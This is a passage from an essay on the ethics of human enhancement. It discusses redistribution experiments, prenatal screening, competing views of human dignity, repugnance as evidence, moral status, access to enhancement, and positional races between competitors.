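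When a lottery had picked the winner, 53.5 per cent of the Americans split the money equally. When the better worker had won, only 15.3 per cent did. More of the Norwegians chose an equal split in both cases, but their share also fell, from 78.4 to 35.6 per cent. A third group also divided lottery winnings, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the loser gained. This hardly changed how many people chose an equal split. The onlookers cared much more about where the inequality came from than about what it cost to remove.

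This is good evidence for part of Sandel's claim, since people redistribute less when they think a fortune was earned. But Almås and colleagues estimate that only 37.5 per cent of the Americans and 42.5 per cent of the Norwegians are "meritocrats", who accept unequal pay for unequal performance but not for unequal luck. Most of the rest would split the money equally in both cases or leave it where it was in both. Each onlooker made only one decision, so the researchers infer these shares by comparing groups. If enhancement made all success look earned, it would change the behaviour of hardly anyone but the meritocrats, though they are numerous enough to decide an election about taxes.

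The results also cast doubt on how much solidarity of Sandel's kind there is to lose. Onlookers in the performance group knew who had done better, but not whether the winner had tried harder or been born with quicker eyes. Anyone who took Sandel's view of talent would have had some reason to hesitate before rewarding her, yet most onlookers let her keep more than half the money. Many people already seem to treat natural ability as earned. Success may encourage this. In *Attitudes to inequality*, a review of such research, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) find the evidence consistent with a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about the sources of inequality.

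None of the onlookers had to compare natural luck with a parent's choice, which is the comparison that matters for enhancement. The closest evidence comes from *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), in which people voted on redistribution. The largest group wanted to compensate others for their social circumstances and for brute luck, meaning luck that a person couldn't have avoided by choosing differently, but not for a lack of effort or for losing a gamble. A parent's decision about genes is brute luck for the child, so voters like these should still want to help a child whose parents declined to enhance her. They might be less willing to help an adult who had turned down a memory pill.

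Knowing that a fortune came from luck doesn't make people everywhere want to share it. In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that views differ between countries mainly on whether inequality caused by luck is fair. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit* (2026), most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. In another study, described in NHH's *Fair or Unfair*, adults could redistribute a reward that had gone to only one of two children. In Norway, 62 per cent split it equally, compared with 19 per cent in Shanghai. The link Sandel draws between luck and sharing may therefore depend partly on the society.

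People can also support redistribution for reasons unrelated to luck. *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) found that support is stronger where people attribute the fortunes of the rich to selfishness. If voters thought rich families had bought their children's talents, they might tax those families more heavily than they do now. The poor would then get the money because voters resented the rich, and the rich might feel no solidarity with the poor.

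The experiments are also limited because the onlookers were dividing other people's money, while Sandel is interested in whether the lucky will give up some of their own. An onlooker has nothing to lose whether the stakes are 6 dollars or 6,000. The small sums are probably less of a problem, since Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found in *Just Cheap Talk* that high stakes made no significant difference to the fairness preferences they measured.

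### Prenatal screening

Prenatal screening is the closest we have to a real test of Sandel's prediction, because it already lets parents choose something that used to be left to chance. Marteau and Drake (1995), in *Attributions for disability*, asked people in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom to read one of two stories about a mother whose child is born with Down's syndrome. In one, she had declined a test, and in the other, the hospital had never offered her one. The readers included pregnant women, other members of the public, geneticists and obstetricians. In every group and every country, the mother's screening history affected their judgements more than anything else. They saw the mother who declined the test as having had control over the outcome, and they partly blamed her for it.

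Some people report this change in themselves. *Harms to "Others" and the Selection Against Disability View* quotes Dena Davis, who used to feel sympathy when she saw a woman in the supermarket with a child who had Down's syndrome. Twenty years later she was more likely to wonder why the woman hadn't been tested. That reaction can easily lead to resentment of the cost. Catholic Culture's *The Faustian Cost of Prenatal Testing*, an article hostile to testing, reports that the newspaper columnist Claire Rayner attacked one couple for refusing prenatal tests, complaining that they would not pay the full price of their choice because society would have to share the burden.

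In *What Do Parents of Children with Down Syndrome Think about Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing*, a group of parents feared that an easy and safe blood test would make people treat a child with Down syndrome as the parents' own responsibility. Some said that others had already judged them for declining an earlier, less accurate test. *Routinization of prenatal screening with the non-invasive prenatal test* cites a Canadian study in which over half of pregnant women were at least somewhat concerned that routine testing might reduce the resources available to people with Down syndrome. It also reports that Dutch women who accepted the test were less likely than those who declined it to think that care for these children was well arranged. This could mean that poor support leads women to test, rather than the reverse.

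These findings all concern blame and fear, and none of them measures whether societies spent less on disabled people, or helped them less, as screening spread. A voter can think a mother should have taken the test and still want her son to have a good school. A proper study would compare places that introduced screening early with similar places that introduced it late, and see whether support for disabled people fell further in the first group.

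Even if support fell, that would not show that Sandel had found the cause. The personal essay *What is so complicated about prenatal testing for Down syndrome* is by someone whose brother has the condition, and who wonders what the brother's life would be like if there were more people like him. People who know someone with a disability tend to have more positive attitudes to disability, and screening means there are fewer people with Down's syndrome to get to know. Attitudes could harden for that reason alone, without anybody blaming the parents. Attitudes to people who stayed unenhanced might harden in a similar way if nearly everyone else were enhanced, because few others would have an unenhanced friend or relative.

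## Human dignity in two senses

People who feel no solidarity with someone may still owe her respect. Many bioconservatives think enhancement also threatens the basis of that respect, which they call human dignity. But "dignity" has two senses. It can mean an equal worth that every person has simply by being a person. A murderer has as much of it as anyone else, which is why his guards may not torture him. It can also mean an excellence that a life or an act shows to a greater or lesser degree, as when someone bears a painful illness with patience and humour.

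A person can lose dignity in the sense of excellence without losing dignity in the sense of equal worth. If a climber takes a drug that makes Everest easy, her ascent may be less admirable, and she may lose some dignity in the first sense. But she still has the same worth as anyone else, and harming her would be just as wrong.

Francis Fukuyama uses "dignity" to mean equal worth. He writes in *Our Posthuman Future* that people have an essential quality "worthy of a certain minimal level of respect". Leon Kass usually uses the word to mean excellence. In a 1990 essay on death with dignity, he wrote that we can't expect to find dignity in every human being, "like a nose or a navel". Later, in *Defending Human Dignity* (2007), he included both senses, distinguishing the basic dignity of "human being" from the full dignity of "being human". Under Kass, the President's Council on Bioethics wrote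 in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) of "the dignity of the naturally human way of activity". Dignity here must mean excellence, since equal worth belongs to people and not to their ways of doing things.

### Factor X

Fukuyama argues that something essential remains when we strip away people's accidental traits, such as skin colour, class, looks and talent, which we think should not affect how much respect they get. He calls this essence Factor X. Everyone has it, so everyone deserves equal respect. Factor X is the whole that reason, language, emotion, moral choice and other capacities form together, rather than any one of them, and it rests on the genes that human beings share. Altering some of those genes might damage the whole, and human rights would then lose their basis. Fukuyama concludes that we should not want "to disrupt either the unity or the continuity of human nature".

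The stripping away is plausible as a description of how we ought to treat people. A court shouldn't give a clever defendant more rights than a slow one. But it doesn't follow that people have the same rights because of some further quality underneath. Roache and Clarke also question Fukuyama's claim that an essential quality has always underpinned our sense of who we are. They doubt that a male professor in the United States today shares much of that sense even with many other Americans, let alone with people from other periods. This is a fair objection to what Fukuyama says about our self-image, but it doesn't refute Factor X, because people could share an essential quality without knowing it.

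Fukuyama has a good reason for denying that Factor X is a single capacity. Newborn babies can't reason and some adults will never speak, so neither ability could be the basis of the respect we owe everyone. Combining the capacities makes this problem worse, because anyone who lacked one of them would lack Factor X. Fukuyama avoids the problem by appealing to genes, since a baby who can't reason yet has a genetic endowment that will let her learn to.

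Some children, however, have genetic disorders so severe that they will never reason or speak. If they lack Factor X, Fukuyama has to deny them equal respect, which he surely doesn't want to do. If they have it, a person can have Factor X even with a genome that differs from the usual one in ways that matter enormously. It would be strange if those children had it but a child whose genome had been edited to improve memory did not.

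The step from changing a part to endangering the whole is also weak. Every child has a few dozen mutations that neither parent had, so human nature has never had perfect genetic continuity. Correcting the mutation that causes Huntington's disease would permanently change a family's genes, but nobody thinks the descendants would have less claim to respect. Fukuyama accepts therapy and could say that this correction restores what is typical of human beings. But he would then be using human nature as a standard for what we should leave alone, and that needs its own defence.

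Fukuyama's better argument for caution, made in a short 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy*, is that our good traits are bound up with our bad ones, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. If he is right, parents who tried to rid their children of jealousy might produce adults who cared about nobody. That is a serious reason not to tamper with emotions before we understand them, but a much weaker reason to refuse a better memory. Since the argument concerns side effects, research could in principle answer it. Fukuyama also worries about drugs such as Prozac and Ritalin, but Factor X can't explain why, because it rests on genes and these drugs don't change them.

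Roache and Clarke complain that Fukuyama insists Factor X exists while admitting that there is no simple answer to what it is. That alone isn't damning, because people knew they needed air long before anyone discovered oxygen. But they also knew that drowning would deprive them of air, whereas Fukuyama gives us no way to tell which changes would destroy Factor X.

### Achievement and effort

For Kass and the President's Council, a central problem with enhancement drugs is that they might take the achievement away from the person who uses them. Sandel thought this problem secondary. As Kass puts it, "A drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage." *Beyond Therapy* argues that when people improve themselves by study or training, they can understand how what they do leads to what they become. A boy who is afraid of dogs can see how spending time with a gentle one might help. If he took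 a drug instead, he would only have to swallow it, and it would act on his brain whether or not he understood it. The result would be less his own doing, and so less worthy of admiration.

He is right, because courage involves facing danger in spite of fear. But the problem is the fearlessness, not the drug. Neurologists have studied a woman, called S.M., whose damaged amygdala leaves her almost unable to feel fear. She handled snakes in a pet shop with great curiosity, and nobody would call that brave. Kass's objection would not apply to a drug that left a soldier's fear intact and helped him act well despite it.

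The argument also depends on how much of a person's effort the enhancement replaces. A brain implant that gave you fluent French overnight would replace the learning, but a pill that let you study for four hours at a stretch instead of two would only let you do more of it. Coffee acts on the brain whether or not the drinker understands how, and nobody thinks less of Balzac's novels because he drank so much of it. Even the implant would take away only the achievement of learning French. You could still talk to your French grandmother, which may be why you wanted to speak the language.

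If an achievement's dignity comes from effort, natural talent should reduce that dignity just as enhancement would. A girl who teaches herself to read at four without trying would show less dignity than a classmate who struggles until he is eight. Sandel, who admires Joe DiMaggio's effortless grace, could hardly accept this. The girl's talent is no more her doing than the effect of a pill would be, even if, as Kass could say, it is at least her own. Enhanced people might well make as much effort as before. A mathematician who could think twice as fast might move on to harder problems and get just as stuck.

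The Council's argument identifies something we would lose through some enhancements. It works best against technologies that deliver the result of an activity without the activity, when the activity was the point, as with a helicopter ride to the top of Everest. But people are free to take the helicopter, and it is hard to see why they should be less free to take a drug that offers a similar shortcut.

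### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) is a reply to the bioconservatives. Bostrom thinks two fears lie behind their talk of dignity. One is that being posthuman would be degrading in itself, so people would harm themselves by becoming posthuman. The other is that posthumans would threaten ordinary humans.

Kass fears degradation. He says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that turning him into more than a man might do so too. He thinks we should have special respect for the nature we were given. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned. Kass concedes this about diseases such as smallpox, but Bostrom extends the point to human character. In a passage that Roache and Clarke quote, he observes that our nature is also the source of murder, rape, torture and racism.

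Kass also appeals to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugged and contented people live without love or ambition. Bostrom replies that Huxley wasn't describing enhancement, because the novel's rulers use technology to stunt people, for example by adding alcohol to the fluid in which they grow lower-caste embryos. Transhumanists, by contrast, want people to have greater capacities and to choose them for themselves. Bostrom's reply seems right about the castes but is less convincing about soma, the novel's happiness drug, which the characters take gladly. People might choose contentment over everything else that Kass values even if no ruler made them.

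Bostrom takes the threat to ordinary humans seriously but doesn't think it justifies a ban on enhancement. He would rather have institutions that give rights to everyone who needs them, "be they male or female, black or white, flesh or silicon". Whether greater capacities would bring a higher moral status is a separate question.

Bostrom then distinguishes the same two senses of dignity and argues that posthumans could have both. They could have equal worth, because greater capacities are no reason to deny someone basic respect. They could also have excellence, perhaps more than we do, if they were wiser or had more self-control. Bostrom suggests that a hunter-gatherer might already think of us as posthuman. We read, live in cities, fly and live much longer than our distant ancestors, yet these changes haven't degraded us or taken away our moral status. He says bioconservatives apply a double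 standard if they accept these changes but assume that biological enhancement would be different.

Kass has an answer to the charge of a double standard. Children spend years learning to read, so literacy comes to them through their own activity in a way that a drug's effects do not. But that doesn't cover every change on Bostrom's list. People do nothing to gain the extra decades of life that come from growing up with clean water. Dutch men are far taller than their ancestors of 150 years ago, largely because they were better fed as children, which was not their own doing. If passive improvements like these have left our dignity intact, being passive isn't enough to make an enhancement a threat to it.

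Bostrom shows that posthumans could have dignity, but not that they would. A society might use the technology mainly to make people cheerful and obedient. Its members would still have equal worth, but less excellence than we do. In a later essay, *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), Bostrom accepts that enhancement could lower dignity in the sense of excellence as well as raise it. The outcome would depend on which enhancements people chose.

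### Whether dignity is a useless concept

Ruth Macklin, an American bioethicist, thinks we should stop using the word "dignity". In *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, she argues that dignity in medical ethics means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. When people demand a "dignified" death, for example, they usually want doctors to respect their wishes about treatment. Where the word seems to mean more, she finds it hopelessly vague, because nobody gives criteria for telling when an act violates dignity. She makes the same complaint about an earlier report on cloning by the President's Council.

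One answer to Macklin is that we owe respect to people who have no autonomy. Suppose the staff of a nursing home dress a man with severe dementia as a clown for their own amusement. They wrong him even though he doesn't notice, has no family, and never said anything about costumes. Macklin can say that they fail to respect him as a person, but "respect for persons" then means more than respect for autonomy, and it seems no less vague than "dignity".

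Dignity can also conflict with autonomy. In the early 1990s Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned a living by letting nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress. He wore protective clothing and wanted to keep the job. A mayor banned the show, and in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban, ruling that the show violated human dignity. The court overruled Wackenheim's choice, so by "dignity" it clearly meant something more than his autonomy. Those who think the court was wrong will see the case as a reason to drop the concept, but they can't say the concept made no difference to the outcome.

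Bioconservatives also appeal to dignity to overrule adults' choices, in this case the choice to enhance themselves. Wackenheim's job might have been degrading because the customers used him as a projectile, but nobody uses a woman as a thing when she takes a pill to improve her memory. To show that she violates her own dignity, bioconservatives need another argument, such as Factor X or the one about effort, and appealing to dignity doesn't fix any weaknesses in that argument.

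Suzy Killmister, in *Dignity: not such a useless concept* (2010), defends the concept of dignity, which she defines as the capacity to live by one's own standards. This definition explains why leaving a modest patient half naked in a corridor offends her dignity even if she consented to every treatment. But it would do little to help bioconservatives, because a scholar who thought she ought to make her mind as good as she could would gain dignity by enhancing it.

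### Repugnance as evidence

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, Kass wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. But he thinks revulsion is evidence, because someone who recoils from a practice may be responding to a real wrong that she can't put into words.

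In a passage that Roache and Clarke quote, Kass asks whether anyone can fully justify our horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, rape, or murder. If we can't justify the horror, he says, that is no reason to distrust it. Rape and murder are poor examples, because we can easily justify our horror by pointing to the terrible harm they do to the victim. Mutilating a corpse is a better example, since most people are surer that it is wrong than they are of any explanation.

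But people have also felt repugnance at things that were innocent. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and many of the rest would have said the idea disgusted them. By 2021, 94 per cent approved. The disgust of 1958 probably felt much the same as disgust at mutilating a corpse, so we can't use the strength of the feeling to decide which to trust.

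Roache and Clarke think our moral intuitions are usually a good guide in familiar situations and a worse one in new ones. They disagree with the philosopher Peter Singer, who would discard moral intuitions altogether because they evolved for life in small groups. They are especially wary of intuitions that are hard to explain or conflict with our other beliefs. Unease about enhancement is both hard to explain and a reaction to something unfamiliar.

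Roache and Clarke also suspect two biases. People tend to think an outcome likely if it comes easily to mind, and *Brave New World* comes to mind much more easily than any story in which enhancement turns out well. When Roache and Clarke searched for the title on Google in June 2007, they got about 21 million hits. People also tend to think an outcome more likely when they dread it. The hits show that the phrase is famous, but not that it has distorted anyone's judgement, and Roache and Clarke cite no experiment on attitudes to enhancement. The same biases could mislead supporters of enhancement, since someone thrilled by the thought of living to 500 may underestimate the risks for that reason.

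Their proposal doesn't depend on these suspicions, though. They recommend what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our intuitions and principles to each other until they fit. Repugnance then gives us a reason to look for something wrong, and if we find it, we take the repugnance more seriously. They call this "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance".

Suppose a widower takes a pill the morning after his wife dies and feels fine by lunchtime. Many people would recoil from this. On reflection, they might say that grief is part of understanding what he has lost, and that the pill has cut him off from that understanding. Others can examine this reason and use it to judge how far the objection extends. It counts against a pill that abolishes grief, but doesn't apply to one that helps him remember his wife's stories.

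Yuval Levin, a conservative writer whom Roache and Clarke discuss, sees a drawback in this procedure. A taboo gets its authority from people not debating it, so weighing its pros and cons gradually destroys it. He nevertheless concludes that conservatives in a democracy have to make their case in public. Levin and Kass also warn that people get used to anything, and Roache and Clarke expect unease about enhancement to fade as enhancements spread. Whether that would be good depends on whether the unease is prejudice or wisdom, and we couldn't tell which from the fact that it faded.

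### The Catholic position

The Catholic Church bases equal worth on God rather than on genes. Its most detailed recent statement on transhumanism is *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), written by the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians who advise the Vatican, and published with Pope Leo XIV's approval. It describes human dignity as an unearned gift. Quoting earlier Church teaching, it adds that this gift is irrevocable, but that people's free choices can either show it fully or obscure it. So Catholics recognise something like both senses of dignity, in that everyone has the same permanent worth but people's lives express it more or less well.

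This makes the Catholic position different from Fukuyama's. If dignity is an irrevocable gift from God, then no change to a person's genes can remove it, and enhanced people have the same worth as anyone else. The International Theological Commission holds that the immortal soul gives human beings a transcendence that transhumanism "can neither achieve nor surpass". A Catholic therefore can't argue that enhancement would destroy the basis of human rights. The objection has to be that enhancement expresses a bad attitude or would lead people to treat each other badly.

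Two other Vatican documents concern artificial intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes human intelligence as a gift and an essential aspect of how God created people in his image. It proposes judging each use of AI partly by whether it promotes human dignity. Since dignity is an irrevocable gift that nobody can have more or less of, "promotes" presumably means helping people to live in a way that befits it. The *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a papal letter of high authority, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

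The International Theological Commission doesn't condemn all enhancement. It regards the desire to surpass oneself as part of human nature, but it asks how far people may go in improving their abilities while keeping the human good as their goal, and it calls for a balance between what is technically possible and what is "humanly sensible". It objects to transhumanists seeking fulfilment through technology. In its view, Christians hope to become more than human through union with God, which is his gift, whereas transhumanists hope to do so through technology and might end up "subhuman" instead. People who doubt that God exists have no reason to accept this contrast, but the Commission's other objections are easier to separate from its theology.

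One objection is that transhumanists resent the human condition, especially the body. Some may, but people can love what they have and still hope for something better, as they can with Mozart's music. A more serious objection is that a culture of enhancement might accept people only on condition that they become more perfect, and that those who didn't might come to seem "superfluous". People's equal worth doesn't protect them if others stop recognising it, and some parents of children with Down's syndrome already have a similar worry about the spread of prenatal tests.

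The International Theological Commission uses disability as its main example of what people overlook when they dream of perfection. It argues that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that a disability can be an occasion for "good, wisdom and beauty", though it doesn't say that God directly wills congenital disabilities. Many disabled people would agree about their own lives. This doesn't imply that more vulnerability would be better, or that anyone should refuse a treatment that reduced it.

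## Equality of moral status and equality of chances

Many bioconservatives fear that enhancement would lead people to stop treating each other as equals. But the complaint that enhancement threatens equality can mean several things. Enhanced people might have a higher moral status than everyone else, or others might treat them as if they had. Enhancement might be available only to families rich enough to afford it, or everybody might have to buy it just to keep up. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If the state gave enhancements away, for example, poor families could have them too, but people who didn't want them would feel more pressure to take them.

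### The proposed treaty

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) think human rights depend on our all belonging to one species, and they fear that genetic engineering could lead to war. If genetic engineers managed to make "better" children, they argue, a new species or subspecies would emerge, and its members would probably see ordinary humans as savages, "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans who saw this coming might kill the newcomers first. Annas and colleagues therefore call experiments that alter the species potential weapons of mass destruction.

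Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, that would require member countries to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that somebody had deliberately altered in a heritable way. No country could join with reservations. They allow that humanity might one day decide to alter itself, but they want a body representing everyone to make that decision. Until then, they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

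The treaty doesn't match the fear very closely. It would forbid parents to remove the Huntington's mutation from an embryo, though doing so wouldn't lead to anyone's enslavement, and it would let adults take any drug or somatic treatment, however powerful. Annas and colleagues could defend such a broad ban on grounds of safety, since they think the danger to the children alone justifies the treaty. But that reason would no longer apply if the technique became safe.

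No such treaty exists. France and Germany proposed a narrower one, against human cloning only, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). National governments have done more. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts more than 50 countries whose laws or regulations restrict heritable modification, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty on biomedicine.

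People have often massacred those they thought inferior, which gives the fear of slaughter some support. But the killers and their victims had no real difference in capacities. The Hutu and Tutsi of Rwanda, for example, spoke the same language and went to the same churches. Since massacres happen even among people who share the same nature, we can't assume that a difference in nature would cause them.

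The scenario also requires two separate groups, each afraid of the other. The first enhanced children would have unenhanced parents, and most would have unenhanced cousins and teachers. If families chose different enhancements at different times, abilities would vary widely rather than divide people into two camps. The danger would be greater if an army or a sect enhanced only its own members. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, adds that people with very different capacities might no longer be able to empathise with the rest of us. But he argued earlier, in *Moral Enhancement*, that some enhancements might give people better motives, and these are much less open to the objection that they would harm others.

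### Thresholds and scales

Annas and colleagues worry about how people would treat each other. A separate question is whether enhanced people really would have a higher moral status, meaning their interests and rights would count for more. Suppose Ruth is an ordinary woman and Ines is a posthuman who thinks and feels in ways that Ruth can't understand.

Allen Buchanan, in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), holds that anyone with enough of certain capacities is a person, and that all persons have the same moral status. The capacities include acting for reasons, being accountable to others, and seeing oneself as someone who lasts through time. Having more than enough of them doesn't raise a person's status, just as a driver who passes her test with no mistakes doesn't get a better licence than one who barely passes. On this view Ruth and Ines are equals. Klincewicz and Frank (2019),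 in *Genomic Obsolescence*, make a similar comparison with tuning a car's engine, which doesn't change whether the speed limit applies to the car. Buchanan's best evidence is that people differ a good deal in how well they reason, yet hardly anybody concludes that the best reasoners have a stronger right to life.

Moral status might instead rise steadily with capacity. Ines would then rank far above Ruth, but Ruth would also rank above her brother if she were a little more thoughtful than he is. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, describes such a view and says he knows of nobody who holds it. Anyone who held it could not object that enhancement would introduce unequal status, because status would already be unequal. Enhancement could even reduce the inequality if the people with the lowest status received it first.

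McMahan thinks a second threshold is more plausible. Ruth and her brother would still be each other's equals, but both would rank below Ines. He imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. Suppose it is permissible to kill one innocent person only when nothing else will prevent about 1,000 others from being wrongfully killed. McMahan suggests that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one of us. Justifying the killing of one supra-person might require saving 1,100 of us, or even 2,000. Ruth would then have less protection than she has today, but only when supra-persons' lives were at stake.

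Differences in status may not fully explain these numbers, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and can enjoy life more. A hospital with one dose of a drug might give it to a child of five rather than a man of ninety because she has more years to lose, not because she has higher moral status. David DeGrazia, in *Genetic enhancement, post-persons and moral status*, distinguishes accounts of status based on respect from accounts based on interests. On a simple interest-based account, the same toothache would matter equally in Ruth and in Ines, but Ines's death might be the greater loss. That would sometimes give doctors a reason to save Ines first, but Ruth's interests would still count as much as equal interests of Ines's.

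McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities we already have wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. But our self-consciousness developed from simpler capacities in animals, and he thinks something equally new might develop from ours. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many philosophers doubt we have, or be able to feel another person's experiences while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He finds the idea that the only important threshold lies just beneath us "too congenial to be true".

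McMahan's speculations are a fair warning against flattering ourselves, but he admits that they prove nothing. Someone who believes in a second threshold has to explain which capacity marks it and why that capacity gives its owner stronger rights. Feeling other people's pain might make Ines very kind, but we don't think killing a kind person is harder to justify than killing a selfish one.

Even if a second threshold exists, Ruth's moral status might not be far below Ines's. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) argues that thresholds mark moderate changes in status rather than radical ones, partly because it would be odd if a tiny difference in capacity made an enormous moral difference. If so, the gap between Ruth and Ines might be more like the gap between a status of 1,000 and one of 900 than the one most people now see between themselves and a pig.

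Thomas Douglas argues in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013) that Buchanan fails to answer the worry that beings with higher status might harm us. His 2015 paper gives an example that doesn't involve killing. We think it permissible to run a political system that young children can't vote in and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. People like Ines might claim the same right to replace our institutions with ones too complicated for Ruth.

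Ruth can reasonably reply that we keep young children from voting because they can't yet judge what is good for them, whereas she can. Ines's greater ability doesn't take hers away. Most voters today couldn't explain how a central bank sets interest rates, but they can still vote out the government that appoints its governor. Ines might have good reasons to let experts like herself run more things, but she would also have reason to let Ruth keep her vote.

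### Status and its recognition

An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1850 had the same moral status as the man who owned her, though the law and most of her white neighbours failed to recognise it. If enhanced people treated Ruth as property, they would probably be making the same mistake, and she would be entitled to resist. If Ruth had actually lost that status, some of what they did to her might not be wrong.

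Showing that everyone has equal status would therefore not make Ruth safe. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal and owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. The fear of slaughter doesn't depend on Fukuyama's Factor X or any other theory of status, because people need only believe they are superior to turn on those they consider inferior. The preamble to the proposed treaty also expresses concern that the engineered children themselves might be "treated unequally or deprived of their human rights". A ban could make this worse for any child born in breach of it, since her existence would be evidence of a crime.

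Klincewicz and Frank point out that IVF did not lead people to treat the children as products. This is only mildly encouraging, because children born through IVF are no stronger or cleverer than others, so nobody had much reason to rank them higher. History better supports their practical suggestion to strengthen the laws that guarantee equal treatment, and to extend them to unenhanced people if necessary. Such laws have not ended racism, but they have made it much harder to keep a whole group of people out of schools, jobs and voting booths.

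### Who could afford it

The best-known version of the worry about access comes from the biologist Lee Silver. According to Annas and colleagues, he expects parents to want better genes for their children for the same reason they now want early education, to give them a head start. He thinks the market will supply these genes whether or not that is desirable, and that humanity would eventually divide into the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

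Rich people already pass on money, schooling and useful friends. A child couldn't lose enhanced genes as he could lose money, but the genes would get diluted over generations. If an enhanced man has a child with an unenhanced woman, and the effects of the genes simply add up, the child will get about half of his advantage. If that child also has a child with an unenhanced person, the grandchild will get about a quarter. A hereditary upper class would last only if enhanced people mostly married each other or kept paying for new edits. Unenhanced families wouldn't be shut out for good either, since parents in any generation could have their embryos edited if they could afford it.

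The price of editing embryos may not fall as far as optimists expect. Sequencing a human genome cost about 100 million dollars in 2001 and now costs less than 1,000, but editing an embryo also requires IVF. Decades after the first IVF baby was born in 1978, a single cycle in the United States still typically costs 15,000 dollars or more, because it takes drugs, doctors and skilled laboratory staff.

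Embryo screening gives some idea of who would buy enhancement first. The patient CBS News described spent about 10,000 dollars at Nucleus. With one cycle of IVF, the total is at least 25,000 dollars, nearly a third of a typical American household's yearly income before tax. These prices exclude most poor families who have no help with the bill. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* says that genetic enhancement, too, would now reach only the privileged few who can get advanced fertility treatment. So far the others aren't missing much, because even on Nucleus's own figures, choosing among embryos gains only a few IQ points.

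Governments could pay for enhancements, as Israel pays for IVF until a woman has two children. Israelis use IVF more than almost anyone else. Julian Savulescu (2019), in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, says that states could distribute enhancements outside the market, and that good regulation could even reduce natural inequality. For instance, a health service might offer a memory treatment first to people with the worst memories.

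Annas and colleagues call equal access "pie in the sky". In 2002, they wrote that fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care and that over 40 million Americans had no health insurance. They are right that worldwide access would be a very long way off, but so is worldwide access to heart transplants, and nobody thinks surgeons should stop doing them until everyone can have one.

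Savulescu objects that forbidding some people a longer life because others can't have it is levelling down, which makes some people worse off and nobody better off. This seems right for longer life. If a banker lives to 120, a cleaner who dies at 80 has lost nothing she would otherwise have had, except perhaps some peace of mind. But if the banker's children use their enhanced memories to take university places that the cleaner's children would have won, barring the enhancement would make the cleaner's children better off.

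### A race for position

University places and promotions are positional goods, which are valuable to their holders because others have less of them. Using enhancement to win such goods can leave everyone worse off, even if everyone can afford enhancement.

Suppose two lawyers, Clara and David, want the same partnership, and their firm will choose whoever works longer hours. A drug would let either of them work longer. Whoever has the advantage gains 5 and the other loses 5, and anyone who takes the drug loses 2 through its price and side effects. The extra hours benefit no one else. In each pair of numbers below, Clara's result comes first.

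| | David abstains | David takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara abstains** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **Clara takes the drug** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If David abstains, Clara gets 3 by taking the drug and 0 by abstaining. If he takes it, she gets −2 by taking it too and −5 by abstaining. Either way she gains 3 by taking it, and so does he. In this prisoner's dilemma, they both take the drug, their chances of the partnership are the same as before, and each is 2 worse off than if both had abstained.

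They can't easily escape by promising each other to abstain, because whoever breaks the promise still gains 3. A binding rule with an expected penalty of more than 3 would stop them both, and both have a selfish reason to vote for it. The rule is not paternalistic, because it doesn't overrule either lawyer's view of their own good. It gives them a result that both prefer and neither can reach alone. Athletes who want to compete without steroids have the same reason to want drug tests.

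The table also shows what Douglas describes as a soft form of coercion. Once Clara has taken the drug, David's only reason to take it is to cut his loss from 5 to 2. He can refuse, but he then bears the larger loss.

The case for a rule changes if the treatment is also good for people regardless of what others have. Call that benefit *b*, the positional advantage *a* and the cost *c*. When both people enhance, their advantages cancel out and each is left with

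*b* − *c*.

So a ban helps both of them only if *b* is less than *c*. For the lawyers' drug, *b* was 0 and *c* was 2. By contrast, if resistance to a disease is worth 6 to whoever has it, gives no positional advantage and costs 2, each person gains 4 from getting it and would lose 4 under a ban. The neighbours might gain too, because they would be less likely to catch the disease. Preventing disease counts as therapy, but the same arithmetic applies to any enhancement that is worth having for its own sake.

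Many enhancements would give people an advantage over others and also benefit them in other ways. Suppose a better memory gives Clara an advantage over David worth 5 and is worth another 4 to her because she loves reading history. If only she has the treatment, she gains 9 and David loses 5. If both have it, each gains 4. David has a serious complaint if Clara can afford the treatment and he can't, but he should ask for the treatment rather than a ban.

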